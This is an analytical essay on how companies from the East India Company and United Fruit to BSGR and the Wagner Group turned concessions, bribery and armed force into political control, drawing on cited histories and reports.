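The Company came close to bankruptcy while its employees were going home rich. They sent their fortunes back by paying cash into the Calcutta treasury in exchange for bills that the Company had to honour in London. The Committee of Secrecy's *Eighth Report*, from a House of Commons inquiry in 1773, shows how the directors lost control of these bills. They had limited Bengal's bills for one season to £70,000, but in October 1769 the Calcutta council opened its treasury to anyone who wanted to deposit money. The bills came due while the Company was paying high dividends and holding unsold tea. When a banking crisis hit Britain in 1772, the Bank of England would not lend the Company enough, so the Company turned to the government.

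Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and council in Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. Burke wrote in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke* that the Act also aimed to reform the shareholders' assembly, give the directors more control over employees abroad, and establish a court to protect Indians from British subjects. The Act did not satisfy him, and a decade later the Select Committee for which he drafted reports still described Indians of all ranks as reduced to misery.

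The India Act of 1784 went further by creating a Board of Control, made up of ministers and privy councillors, that could read and change the Company's orders on government, war and revenue. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over government from the Company. Parliament could impose these changes because it could withhold the charter the Company needed to govern, a power neither the nawab nor the emperor ever had.

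### Lobengula and the Rudd Concession

A century later Cecil Rhodes, a diamond magnate in southern Africa, obtained a foothold far more cheaply. In October 1888 his agents Charles Rudd, Rochfort Maguire and Francis Thompson persuaded Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, to sign away the minerals of his kingdom. According to South African History Online's *Rudd Concession by King Lobengula of Matabeleland*, the agents promised him £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and an armed steamboat on the Zambezi, or £500 instead of the steamboat if he preferred.

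Lobengula had his own reasons to sign the concession. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Land and the British South Africa Company* quotes his complaint in it about all the people pestering him for grants, and a single concession-holder might keep the others away. He also thought he had limited what the holders could do. The Zimbabwe Field Guide records that Rudd promised orally to bring no more than ten white men, to dig nowhere near towns and to obey the king's laws. The written text left out these promises and gave the holders full power to do whatever they thought necessary to extract the minerals.

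Lobengula repudiated the concession within months and sent envoys to Queen Victoria, but the senior British officials in the region favoured Rhodes. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in December 1888 that Lobengula was an independent king and that Britain's High Commissioner had no power to sanction his concessions. Rudd's side was already using the exclusivity clause. In March 1889 an MP asked about a report that Ndebele soldiers under one of Rudd's European agents had expelled a competitor, Alfred Haggard. If the report was true, Lobengula's own soldiers were enforcing the concession against Rudd's competitors.

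Rhodes used the concession to support his case in London, and in October 1889 the Crown chartered his British South Africa Company with powers to make treaties, keep a police force and govern. The next year the company sent several hundred police and settlers to occupy Mashonaland, in the east of the territory Lobengula claimed, although he had granted rights to minerals, not land. Lobengula then sold land rights to a rival businessman, Eduard Lippert, apparently hoping to set the two men against each other, but Rhodes's company bought those rights from Lippert. In 1893 the company conquered the Ndebele with the help of machine guns, and Lobengula died while fleeing. In 1918 Britain's highest court for colonial cases ruled that the unsold land belonged to the Crown. The company governed the country until 1923.

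### Arms, allies or London?

Military superiority explains the war of 1893 well, but it is a poor explanation for Plassey because most of the army facing Clive's disciplined soldiers did not fight. Buxar is better evidence of military superiority, though by then the Company was paying for its army with money and districts that its Indian allies had given it. Clive told Pitt that Indian soldiers would readily enlist because the Company paid and treated them better than local rulers did.

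In *Bengal: The British Bridgehead* (1987), P. J. Marshall stresses that the Company took over a provincial state with working tax collection, and with officials and bankers who were prepared to serve a new ruler. Dalrymple emphasizes the Jagat Seths and the Company's later ability to borrow from Indian financiers. Cooperation from Indian elites seems the strongest explanation for 1757. The Company also had a royal charter, ships and soldiers in the 1680s, when it lost. It had since become stronger, but the larger change was in India, where the empire had broken up into provinces whose elites were willing to bring in an outsider against their own ruler.

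Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) shows that the East India Company had been taxing residents, running courts and commanding soldiers in its settlements since the seventeenth century. It therefore knew how to govern before it had a province, contrary to the picture of merchants who stumbled into power. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), likewise treat such companies as hybrids of business and state, and doubt that superior weapons explain their early success in Asia. On both accounts, the Company is a poor model for an ordinary firm, which can bribe a minister but has no licence from a sovereign to wage war.

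Rhodes needed London's backing much more than the East India Company's employees in Bengal did. London supplied the naval squadron that helped retake Calcutta, but the Company's directors generally wanted peace and often learned of a new nawab months after their employees had installed him. Rhodes had no equivalent of the Jagat Seths, and Lobengula still commanded an army that could have expelled Rudd as it reportedly expelled Haggard. Without the charter, the concession would have lasted only as long as the king chose to honour it.

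## How have fruit and mining companies turned concessions into political control?

Unlike Rhodes, whose concession was backed by a royal charter, the American banana companies that spread through Central America a few years later had only contracts. But these contracts covered so much of a country's transport that its government could come to depend on a single firm.

### United Fruit's contracts in Guatemala

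Boston-based United Fruit, formed in 1899, grew partly out of a railway in Costa Rica. Minor Keith, one of its founders, had completed the line in return for land, and he planted bananas beside the track to give the trains freight. Visualizing the Americas' *Banana Republics* describes how Honduras and Guatemala also gave up fertile land for promises of railways they couldn't afford to build.

Guatemala's dictator, Manuel Estrada Cabrera, hired United Fruit in 1901 to carry mail to the United States. The government had also built most of a railway from the Atlantic coast but had run out of money about 60 miles from the capital. In 1904 Keith agreed to finish it in return for the existing track, the pier at Puerto Barrios, the telegraph line and about 168,000 acres of land. His railway company, later called International Railways of Central America, was legally separate from United Fruit,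 which had acquired about 43 per cent of it by 1936.

Later contracts increased United Fruit's control. In 1924 the Guatemalan government leased it land along 100 kilometres of the Motagua valley for $14,000 a year. In 1930 the company obtained land on the Pacific coast and promised to build a port there, which would have let coffee growers avoid the railway and the Atlantic pier. It never built the port, and in 1936 another dictator, Jorge Ubico, cancelled the obligation and let it keep the land. According to Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer's *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Ubico also asked the company to pay labourers no more than 50 cents a day, so that workers on other estates wouldn't demand higher wages.

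A ruler had little to gain by seizing United Fruit's business. Bananas rot within weeks, so the plantations were worth little without the company's ships and its buyers in the United States, and a dispute could also interrupt the coffee trade. The company escaped the obsolescing bargain for decades because others relied on what it had built. But dictators had granted its contracts, and a government that overthrew them would have no reason to like those terms.

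### The overthrow Zemurray paid for

Several banana companies competed for favours in Honduras. In 1910, according to Country Studies, a US government reference series, President Miguel Dávila gave the Vaccaro brothers of New Orleans a railway concession that barred any rival line within twenty kilometres. This angered Samuel Zemurray, whose Cuyamel Fruit Company also needed railways. He also feared a US plan to refinance Honduras's debts, because American bankers would have supervised the customs service and might have ended his exemption from import duties.

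Zemurray set out to replace the president of Honduras. Libcom's *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911* recounts how he hired Lee Christmas, an American mercenary, to organise a revolt from New Orleans while the Secret Service watched. As the new president, Zemurray chose Manuel Bonilla, who had held the office before and had given the fruit companies tax exemptions and permission to build wharves.

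The rebels took the port of La Ceiba on 25 January 1911, and three days later Dávila asked the United States to intervene. The rebellion killed about 1,000 people, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Honduras (1902-present)*. An American envoy then mediated between the two sides aboard a US warship, and Dávila gave way to a provisional president. Bonilla won the election that followed. Washington prosecuted some of the Americans involved in the rebellion for mounting an illegal expedition, as the US Department of State's *Revolution; friendly mediation of the United States* records, although its own mediation had eased Dávila out of office.

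The World Rainforest Movement, a campaign group, lists the abolition of the banana tax and new land on the Cuyamel river among Zemurray's gains from the revolution. Christmas became head of Bonilla's armed forces. According to Kinzer's *Overthrow* (2006), Bonilla also let Zemurray raise a $500,000 loan in the government's name and use it to reimburse himself for the revolution, which left Hondurans with the debt.

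This is the clearest case of a fruit company choosing a ruler, but it depended on circumstances Zemurray hadn't created. Bonilla already had followers, much as Mir Jafar had in Bengal, so the company needed to supply only ships, guns and a few professional fighters. The United States could have stopped the revolt but arranged a settlement instead. Zemurray later sold Cuyamel to United Fruit for shares, and in 1933 he took control of United Fruit. The company continued to make private arrangements after him, and in the 1970s, as United Brands, it bribed a Honduran president over a banana tax.

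### Land reform and the 1954 coup

A revolution removed Ubico in 1944. Jacobo Árbenz, who became Guatemala's president in 1951, wanted to break United Fruit's monopolies by building a competing road and port on the Atlantic. He also wanted to redistribute land. In June 1952, Decree 900 allowed the government to take uncultivated land from estates larger than 223 acres and give it to landless farmers. Owners received 25-year bonds paying 3 per cent interest, equal to the value they had declared for the land on their taxes.

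United Fruit left about 85 per cent of its land uncultivated, partly as a reserve in case Panama disease ruined its plantations, and it had declared a low value. In March 1953 the government took about 210,000 acres on the Pacific side. *Bitter Fruit* gives these figures for that land:

| | Total | Per acre |
|---|---|---|
| What the company had paid, almost twenty years earlier | | $1.48 |
| Guatemala's offer | $627,572 | $2.99 |
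| US State Department's claim for the company | $15,854,849 | about $75 |

The company claimed 25 times what the government offered. It could hardly dispute a valuation based on its own tax declarations, though the long-dated bonds offered by a poor government were certainly worth less than cash. The company also had little hope in court, because Congress had dismissed most of the Supreme Court's judges after the court tried to suspend the reform in early 1953. Further seizures brought the company's losses to nearly 387,000 acres.

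The company had meanwhile been trying to sway American opinion. UMBC, a university in Maryland, describes press tours on which the company gave journalists material suggesting that communists had infiltrated the government. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, ran the publicity, and the lobbyist Thomas Corcoran approached U.S. officials, some of whom were already friends of the company. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had been a partner in the law firm that represented the company's railway, and his brother Allen ran the CIA.

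In 1952 the CIA planned to arm Guatemalan exiles and ship the weapons on a United Fruit vessel, but the State Department stopped the plan. President Eisenhower's administration revived the idea in 1953 as Operation PBSUCCESS, and that September Allen Dulles agreed to a budget of $3 million. The operation combined radio propaganda, pressure on army officers and a small invasion force under Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel.

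Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras in June 1954 with about 480 men, and local defenders routed two of his columns, including one that policemen and dockworkers helped defeat at Puerto Barrios. But CIA aircraft kept bombing, and Guatemala's officers expected American troops to follow if the rebels lost. They refused to fight for Árbenz, who resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas soon took power, reversed the land reform and returned the company's land.

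### Did United Fruit cause the coup?

Schlesinger and Kinzer argue that Washington might never have acted without the company's lobbying and its connections to the men in charge. Those connections were real, but they show only that the company could get a hearing, not that it persuaded Washington to act.

Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala* (1982) puts more weight on officials' Cold War thinking. They assumed that any government that seized American property and worked with communists must be serving Moscow, so they saw the company's troubles as a symptom of Soviet influence. Piero Gleijeses goes further in *Shattered Hope* (1991). He concludes from interviews with Árbenz's widow and José Manuel Fortuny, a former leader of Guatemala's communist party, that Árbenz really was close to the communists and that they helped design the land reform. On this account, the company's propaganda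 exaggerated a real relationship.

Cullather (2006), in *Secret History, Second Edition*, based on the history he wrote for the CIA from its own files, opens his first chapter with a remark by the communist leader Fortuny: "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." Fortuny had some reason to prefer a version of events in which his party mattered more than fruit, but Cullather's research also supports the anticommunist explanation. The publisher's summary, however, describes the operation as resting on a flawed reading of intelligence. American officials' sincere worry about communism did not make them right about Guatemala. Guatemala's ambassador, Guillermo Toriello, warned them that the opposition was using anticommunism as a cloak, according to a conversation summarised in the US Department of State's *Guatemala, 1952–1954*.

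On 2 July 1954, five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade. A 1958 settlement required the company to give up its railway holding and set up a competitor. If United Fruit had directed American policy, it would presumably have prevented both. The suit isn't conclusive, because a company can capture some government offices and not others, and the Justice Department did not help run the coup. Officials had also delayed the case during the crisis to avoid supporting Árbenz's argument. But the delay ended as soon as foreign policy no longer required it, which still fits Immerman's and Gleijeses's accounts better.

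When Bolivia's revolutionary government nationalised the largest tin mines in 1952, the United States responded with aid. Americans owned only a small part of those mines, so the case isn't equivalent to Guatemala's, but expropriation alone was clearly not enough to trigger a coup. Anticommunism seems a better explanation for the 1954 coup in Guatemala. United Fruit probably mattered most by bringing Guatemala to Washington's attention early and by supplying much of what Americans read about it.

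### Living standards on company land

Evidence from Costa Rica, where United Fruit held a large concession from 1899 to 1984, suggests that the plantations left the people living around them better off, though the political record might imply the opposite.

Méndez and Van Patten, in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (2022), compared places just inside the old boundary of the company's land with places just outside it. The company might have chosen the best land, which would have biased the comparison, so they used a part of the boundary whose position was unrelated to how well people were likely to live there. They followed both sides using detailed census records from 1973 to 2011, a period that includes decades after the company left.

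Living standards were higher on the company's side, and the advantage lasted. An earlier version of *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* estimated that people there were 29 per cent less likely to be poor. Company documents suggest this was because managers struggled to attract and keep workers, so they paid for schools, clinics and other services. They invested more where workers could more easily leave for other jobs. In a monopsony, a market with one dominant employer, that employer can usually hold wages down, but Costa Rican workers had alternatives, notably on coffee farms, which limited the company's power to do so.

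The Cato Institute's *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, which summarises an early draft of the study, says that both local and national effects can be negative where workers can't move. Guatemala under Ubico, whose vagrancy law forced landless men to work on estates for part of the year, was presumably closer to that case. A comparison across a boundary also can't detect a company's effects on the whole country. If United Fruit's tax exemptions left Costa Rica with fewer schools everywhere, people on both sides of the boundary would have been worse off. So the study is good evidence that a plantation company can improve the places where it needs workers, but it doesn't show how much harm the company's political influence did.

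### Simandou

A mining company can influence a government without running the country's railways. In Guinea, BSG Resources (BSGR), part of Israeli billionaire Beny Steinmetz's business group, obtained rights to some of the world's richest iron ore through a president's household.

The mining company Rio Tinto had held four blocks in the ore-bearing Simandou mountains since 1997. According to ICSID's *BSG Resources Limited v. Republic of Guinea* (2022), BSGR applied for some of this land in July 2007 and again in April 2008, when the mines minister refused because the blocks already had an owner. On 28 July 2008 the government revoked Rio Tinto's concession. BSGR applied again eight days later, and on 9 December a new minister took Blocks 1 and 2 from Rio Tinto and gave BSGR a permit to explore them. President Lansana Conté died two weeks later. The government had a legal argument against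 Rio Tinto, which should have returned half its area under the terms of an earlier renewal, but that couldn't explain why the land went to BSGR.

A tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, traced Conté's help for BSGR to payments to Mamadie Touré, who was described as his fourth wife. Much of the money went through intermediaries, including Pentler, a British Virgin Islands company that also offered Touré shares in a BSGR subsidiary, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Award in Guinean bribery dispute made public*. *BSGR to pay Guinea $5.6 million after losing case over Simandou* reported in 2022 that the tribunal concluded she had received at least $9.42 million, directly or indirectly, between August 2009 and May 2012. Conté had died before then and could no longer help the company, but Guinea argued that BSGR was also buying Touré's silence, which would explain why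 it kept paying her.

The rights were worth far more than the bribes. In April 2010 the Brazilian mining company Vale agreed to pay $2.5 billion for 51 per cent of BSGR's Guinean business, which included the nearby Zogota deposit. That price implied that the whole business was worth about $4.9 billion. Vale paid $500 million immediately, more than fifty times what Touré is known to have received.

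The bargain survived Conté's death and the military governments that followed, but not the election of Alpha Condé in 2010. According to Guinea, Condé offered in February 2011 to approve the Vale deal in return for half the sale price. BSGR called this extortion and claimed that he targeted its permits because it refused. Condé launched a review of all mining contracts in 2012 and revoked BSGR's rights in April 2014. As a new ruler, he had reason to reopen a bargain that had profited only his predecessor's circle, and the bribery gave him legal grounds.

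BSGR asked ICSID to restore its rights and lost. OCCRP's *Billionaire Beny Steinmetz Loses Landmark Guinea Bribery Case* (2022) quotes the tribunal's finding of "overwhelming evidence" of corruption over Blocks 1 and 2. The tribunal refused to hear the company's claims on their merits. IISD's *The ICSID tribunal's decision in BSG Resources v. Guinea* (2024) explains that the tribunal also rejected Guinea's counterclaims and made BSGR bear 80 per cent of the costs. Vale won a separate award of more than $1 billion in London for being misled, but BSGR had already gone into administration. A Swiss court sentenced Steinmetz to five years in prison in 2021 for bribing Touré. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2023 and reduced the sentence to three years, half of it suspended. Steinmetz has always denied bribery.

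Simandou is now producing iron ore without BSGR's involvement. A Chinese-led consortium holds Blocks 1 and 2, while Rio Tinto kept a share of the other two and shipped its first cargo from them to Europe in November 2026, according to Jamasmie's *Rio Tinto ships first Simandou iron ore cargo to Europe* (2026). The railway and port should be able to handle 120 million tonnes a year by the end of 2027. Guinea's central bank governor expects the state's revenue from Simandou to rise from $350 million in 2026 to about $2.5 billion in 2040, according to The Rio Times' *Guinea Sees Simandou Revenue at US$2.5B* (2026).

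### Dan Gertler and Och-Ziff

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Dan Gertler, an Israeli diamond trader, built a business on his access to the state. He bought mining assets cheaply from the state and sold them to foreign companies. Investors who wanted a share financed the deals.

One investor was Och-Ziff, a New York hedge fund with about $30 billion under management. Its subsidiary OZ Africa pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to bribe Congolese officials. The US Department of Justice's charge, *United States of America v. OZ Africa Management GP, LLC* (2016), describes an Israeli "DRC Partner" who paid more than $100 million in bribes over about a decade. It doesn't name him, but *Och-Ziff to pay $200 million to settle foreign bribery charges* quotes a source identifying him as Gertler. The charge also doesn't name the two main recipients. "Official 2" closely matches Augustin Katumba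 Mwanke, an adviser to President Joseph Kabila who died on the date given in the charge. Many observers take "Official 1" to be Kabila, whom the United States has not charged.

The payments listed individually add up to about a third of the total:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2008 | Official 2 | $18.5 million |
| June 2008 | Other officials, including judges | $0.5 million |
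| December 2009–January 2010 | Official 2 | $3 million |
| December 2010–February 2011 | Official 1 | $10 million |
| December 2010–February 2011 | Official 2 | $2.1 million |

The money for the judges related to a case involving Africo, a Canadian company that had lost its stake in a copper mine through a Congolese court judgment. According to the charge, Official 2 had arranged the seizure so that the partner could have the mine. Africo appealed, and the partner planned to settle the dispute by buying control of the company. A ruling for Africo might have led its shareholders to reject his offer, so an associate negotiated the price of a verdict by text message. The associate reported that the judges had been told to rewrite their opinion, and the shareholders approved the deal a week later.

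In another transaction, the partner bought a stake in a mine called SMKK from Gécamines, the state mining company, for $15 million and immediately resold it for $75 million. The buyer already had the first right to buy the stake directly from Gécamines. It's hard to see why it paid an extra $60 million unless it believed it needed the partner's goodwill. Press reports identify the buyer as ENRC, a London-listed mining company that denied wrongdoing. Britain's Serious Fraud Office investigated ENRC for a decade, dropped the case in 2023 and has since settled its litigation with ENRC, as RAID's *The ENRC corruption saga is over* (2026) describes.

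Quick resale also protected the sellers from the obsolescing bargain, the shift in bargaining power toward a host government once a company has invested. United Fruit had to resist that shift for decades. Gertler resold SMKK at once, and BSGR sold control of its Guinean business within seventeen months, so the buyers took on most of the risk of a later seizure.

Och-Ziff made a profit of about $91 million on its Congo loans. It then agreed to a criminal penalty of $213 million, which also covered bribery elsewhere in Africa, and OZ Africa later had to pay roughly $135 million to Africo's former shareholders. Congo lost more. The Africa Progress Panel, chaired by Kofi Annan, estimated in 2013 that the state had lost $1.36 billion by underpricing assets in five deals between 2010 and 2012. That figure depends on commercial valuations of mines, which vary widely, but even half that loss would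 be several times the bribes in the charge.

Gertler denies wrongdoing, and no court has tried him over these payments. His financier's guilty plea is weaker evidence against him than the contested Simandou hearings are against BSGR. The US Treasury nevertheless sanctioned him in 2017. He still collects royalties from two mines owned by Glencore, the Swiss-based commodities company. Glencore stopped paying after the sanctions, but Gertler went to the Congolese courts, and in 2018 the company agreed to pay him in euros instead of dollars. Billionaires.Africa (2026) puts this income at roughly $250,000 a day.

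Those royalties have become an obstacle to American policy. In February 2026 Glencore agreed in principle to sell 40 per cent of its interests in the same two mines to the US-government-backed Orion Critical Mineral Consortium. Glencore and Orion CMC's *Proposed acquisition by US-backed Orion Critical Mineral Consortium of a strategic stake* (2026) values the mines at around $9 billion. In June, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Investments in DR Congo Should Address Corruption, Rights* (2026) that Washington might ease the sanctions on Gertler to help the sale. The deal seemed close in October, but due diligence has delayed it. Glencore now hopes to reach the next stage in March 2027, according to Peyper's *Glencore aims for March milestone in $9bn DRC copper deal* (2026).

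## How did the Wagner Group entrench itself in the Central African Republic?

The Wagner Group, a mercenary firm founded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, offered armed men rather than the money BSGR used to get its rights to Simandou. Since 2018 it has guarded President Faustin-Archange Touadéra of the Central African Republic and fought his enemies. In return it has mined gold, almost untaxed, on land it helped take from rebels.

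### A president short of soldiers

By 2017, the second year of Touadéra's presidency, armed groups controlled about 80 per cent of the country, including most of its gold and diamond fields. France had ended its combat mission, UN peacekeepers couldn't pacify the provinces, and a UN arms embargo made it hard to equip the army. Touadéra also had reason to worry about his own officers, since one of his predecessors, François Bozizé, had seized power in 2003 and lost it to rebels ten years later.

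In October 2017 a Central African delegation met Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, in Sochi. The Sentry's *Architects of Terror* (2023), which draws on more than 45 interviews, reports that they discussed political support, security and mining at the same meeting. According to minutes that the news site Mondafrique later published, the Russians urged the delegation to reorganise the army quickly to protect the president. The two sides also considered disguising armed men as employees of a security company. One such company, Sewa Security Services, appeared the next month.

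The first Russian weapons arrived in January 2018 on a military aircraft, with five soldiers and 170 "civilian instructors" who turned out to be Wagner personnel. Russia had notified the UN committee in charge of the arms embargo. Men in Sewa uniforms were soon guarding the president. Valery Zakharov, a former Russian intelligence agent, became the president's security adviser while also representing Wagner.

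Touadéra now depended on guards who were hard to replace and could easily turn on him, so he had strong reasons to keep his side of the bargain.

### Mapping the country's networks

Wagner spent its first three years finding out who held power. *Malicious Markets* (Dukhan and De Koning, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes how Wagner's representatives mapped patronage networks, armed groups' hierarchies, trade routes and ministries' weak points. Much of the study rests on confidential interviews, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

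Wagner also dealt with the rebels while they still held the mines. Zakharov tried to negotiate with several of their leaders. Midas Ressources, a Wagner front company, allegedly paid one rebel group, the UPC, to protect its early work at the Ndassima gold mine. Wagner's representative also pressed rebel leaders and opposition politicians to help Touadéra win the December 2020 election.

### The rebel advance and a parallel army

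Some of the largest armed groups instead joined a coalition behind Bozizé, and in January 2021 they attacked Bangui, the capital. Touadéra credited both Rwanda and Russia with saving the city, though many people credit Wagner. Rwanda had sent troops under its own agreement with him, so even then Wagner was not his only protector.

The attack gave Wagner a reason to expand. Internal documents obtained by *Le Monde* show that Wagner had about 210 personnel at seven sites in July 2018 and nearly 1,500 at 47 sites in September 2021. The Sentry puts the number at about 2,600 at the end of 2021, while Russia said there were never more than 550 instructors, all unarmed. Even 2,600 men could not have held a country larger than mainland France, so Wagner needed local fighters.

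Wagner helped build what amounted to a second army. About 5,000 recruits joined the armed forces in 2021 and 2022 without going through the legal procedure or UN-backed vetting. Wagner trained and equipped about a dozen units, most of them new, and many of the new soldiers came from Touadéra's own ethnic community. The presidency gave the orders for operations in Bangui, and Wagner gave them elsewhere. All 11 soldiers and militiamen interviewed by The Sentry said that Russians commanded them outside the capital. The EU's diplomatic service likewise found, in an internal note in November 2021, that Wagner directly commanded or supervised most deployed units. Wagner had thus gone beyond providing protection to controlling the army in the provinces, though it did not control the whole state.

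Soldiers told The Sentry that Russian commanders had ordered them to kill everyone in some villages, including children, partly to leave no witnesses. In December 2021 Wagner, the army and allied militiamen attacked the village of Boyo. UN investigators counted at least 20 civilian deaths, but attackers and survivors told The Sentry that the number was between 60 and 100. The government denies any part in such atrocities.

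### Gold, timber, fuel and customs

The campaign also gave Wagner control of the mines. Midas had taken over the Ndassima permit from Axmin, a Canadian company that had suspended its project because rebels occupied the site. Dukhan and De Koning say the transfer had no legal basis. In early 2021 Wagner expelled the rebels and then drove out the small-scale miners, reportedly killing some. The mine has been closed to state inspectors since. In 2024 Dmitry Sytii, Wagner's chief representative, reportedly threatened to kill a mining officer who had tried to investigate it.

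Dukhan and De Koning put Wagner's illegally mined gold at no less than $180 million a year. Their other figures show how little of this reaches the state:

| | US$ million a year |
|---|---|
| Wagner's illegally mined gold, minimum | 180 |
| Ndassima's output at estimated capacity | 250 |
| Royalty due on that output, at 3 per cent | 7.5 |
| Surface taxes Midas paid in 2024 | 0.04 |
| Government fuel revenue, 2021 | 41.6 |
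| Government fuel revenue, 2024 | 29.5 |

Mining experts estimated from satellite images that Ndassima can produce about five tonnes of gold a year, but no official has seen production records, so the mine may produce less than $250 million worth. But that figure values gold at $50 a gram. In February 2025, Dubai police seized raw gold from the country worth about $71 a gram. At that price, five tonnes would be worth roughly $355 million.

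Even the minimum figure for Wagner's gold sales is about six times what the government collected from fuel in 2024. The government's domestic revenue is in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so Wagner's gold sales may be nearly as large. Wagner has to pay its fighters and run its mines out of those sales, so its profit is smaller.

Wagner also entered the fuel trade through Petrolex, a front company that began importing in 2022 and became the army's main supplier. Petrolex is apparently exempt from the import monopoly that the energy ministry gave Neptune Oil, a Cameroonian firm, in 2023. Wagner is probably not the main reason that fuel revenue fell, because fuel with a formal tax exemption, including Petrolex's, made up only 8 per cent of petrol and diesel imports in 2024. Trade insiders blame customs agents who let in Neptune's fuel under diplomatic exemptions. A ministry source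 said that some of the profits went back to government insiders, which suggests that Touadéra's circle had rackets of its own.

Wagner and its allies also gained influence in the customs service, which makes it easier to export gold discreetly. Timber is much harder to hide. After Western governments sanctioned Wagner's logging company, Bois Rouge, new front companies continued its exports for a while, but Wagner now appears to have given up logging.

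The government also let Wagner fly aircraft under Central African registration. Two large cargo planes that belonged on paper to the defence ministry carried Wagner's men and equipment between Russia, Syria, Libya, Sudan and other countries.

A referendum on 30 July 2023 benefited both Touadéra and Wagner. With Wagner's help, Touadéra won approval for a constitution that removed the limit on presidential terms and ended parliament's right to approve mining permits, leaving the decision to the president. In January 2024, another Wagner front company received a permit for the Yidéré gold field. Satellite images from the previous month already showed industrial works and an armoured vehicle of a type associated with Wagner there.

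### After the mutiny

On 23 June 2023, five weeks before the referendum, Prigozhin rebelled against Russia's military leadership. The same day, Touadéra's government wrote to Bancroft Global Development, a private American security organisation, asking for an urgent meeting. ABC News' *The US-Russia battle for influence in Africa* reports that the two signed an agreement in September, a month after Prigozhin died in a plane crash.

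Bancroft's founder, Michael Stock, said Touadéra hoped a second partner would bring the Russians into line, because he thought they were neglecting the fight against the rebels in favour of breweries and cultural centres. Stock had an interest in presenting the deal as the president's idea, but the size of Bancroft's operation fits his account. With fewer than 30 people in the country, Bancroft could hardly have replaced Wagner's roughly 1,500 fighters.

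The Russians still took Bancroft seriously. According to Stock, in January 2024 they detained its only employee in Bangui and questioned him for hours, until Touadéra intervened.

The more serious challenge to Wagner came from Moscow. After Prigozhin's death, the defence ministry set up its own force, Africa Corps, which replaced Wagner in Mali in 2025. *Russia asks Central African Republic to replace Wagner with Moscow's Africa Corps* (Koena and Banchereau, 2025) reports that a Russian deputy defence minister demanded the same change in Bangui that year and wanted payment in cash. Central African officials offered gold, uranium and iron instead. They thought Wagner was more effective, partly because it already had connections with their officers.

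### Payment in minerals or in cash

*Wagner et Africa Corps se partagent le terrain* (Kouadio, 2026) cites *Le Monde*, which reported that Moscow had asked for $4 million to $15 million a month. That is $48 million to $180 million a year, and the upper figure equals the minimum estimate of the value of Wagner's gold. Paying in cash might therefore cost the country as a whole no more than paying in minerals.

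Paying Wagner in cash would be much worse for the president, because the money would have to come from the treasury that pays his soldiers and civil servants. The gold had never reached the treasury. Almost all of the 5.7 tonnes that small-scale miners could produce in 2019 left the country illegally, mostly from areas where rebels taxed it. By letting Wagner have the mines, Touadéra gave up revenue he might have collected one day, but he also cut off money the rebels were already receiving.

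Payment in minerals also gives the mercenaries a reason to hold the mines and to keep in office the man who issued the permits. But it can send them to the wrong places, because a village without gold is worth less to them than a mine. It also makes the price of their services hard to determine. Officials at the mines ministry evidently didn't know whether the exchange was fair. The ministry once told Touadéra in a memo that the state had a right to know how much Russia was investing in security, so that it could value the compensation.

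Touadéra also cannot easily take the mines back. Alpha Condé could cancel BSGR's permit in Guinea because the company had no soldiers. At Ndassima, the firm that runs the mine also commands the troops around it, so the obsolescing bargain hardly applies.

Touadéra reportedly agreed in principle to a handover in spring 2026, but it didn't happen. In June, as officials prepared to reshuffle senior security posts, Africa Intelligence's *Touadéra's security apparatus comes under pressure in Bangui* (2026) reported that Wagner's influence was growing. Moscow and Bangui reached a compromise by September. Sytii's forces would keep their security and business contracts, while Africa Corps would reduce its presence in the capital, according to Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026).

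In late November, AFP's *En Centrafrique, le groupe Wagner investit "les moindres espaces possibles"* (2026) described the country as Wagner's last bastion in Africa and the group as still the government's main security partner. Russians there now also produce water, soft drinks, beer and vodka, and sell them for much less than their only competitor, the French group Castel. In March 2023, four masked men dressed like Wagner fighters firebombed one of Castel's facilities. Sytii reportedly runs the drinks company as well.

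### Is Wagner a non-state actor?

Russia's foreign minister hosted the first talks, a Russian military aircraft delivered the first men, and Russian diplomats handled the UN notifications. An ordinary security firm couldn't have obtained any of this support. Manfredi Firmian (2025) argues in *Russia's state capture strategy in Africa, from Wagner to the Africa corps* that Russia used Wagner to pursue its own form of state capture, and that this aim survived Wagner's restructuring after the mutiny.

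Wagner seems to have been more than a branch of the Russian state. It marched against the Russian army, and Moscow tried for more than a year to replace it in Bangui and failed. Sergey Eledinov, in allAfrica's *How Russia Lost the Ability to Leave the Central African Republic* (2026), attributes that failure to money. He argues that the mines pay for the fighters, so the operation no longer needs Moscow's budget, and that direct rule by the defence ministry would destroy the arrangement that makes it affordable. His account of the finances is persuasive, but it understates Russia's remaining influence. Wagner still uses Russian weapons, and Moscow negotiated the compromise that let it stay.

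Wagner is best understood as a state-backed company that gained real independence in one country, much as the East India Company did in Bengal. Its early success is therefore weak evidence of what a private firm could do without a great power behind it. Its survival since 2023 is better evidence, because the Russian government was trying to replace it for much of that time.

### Who captured whom?

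Foreign diplomats and officials have often regarded Touadéra as Wagner's hostage, but The Sentry's sources disagree about whether he was. A former ruling-party official said that Vitalii Perfilev, who took over military matters from Zakharov in 2021, made decisions about the army without asking for the president's approval. Several sources also said that Wagner was preparing Firmin Ngrebada, a former prime minister guarded by a dozen Wagner men, to replace Touadéra if he turned away from Moscow. But nine people who knew the presidency from the inside said that Touadéra made the final decisions, usually through relatives and advisers so that nobody could trace an order to him.

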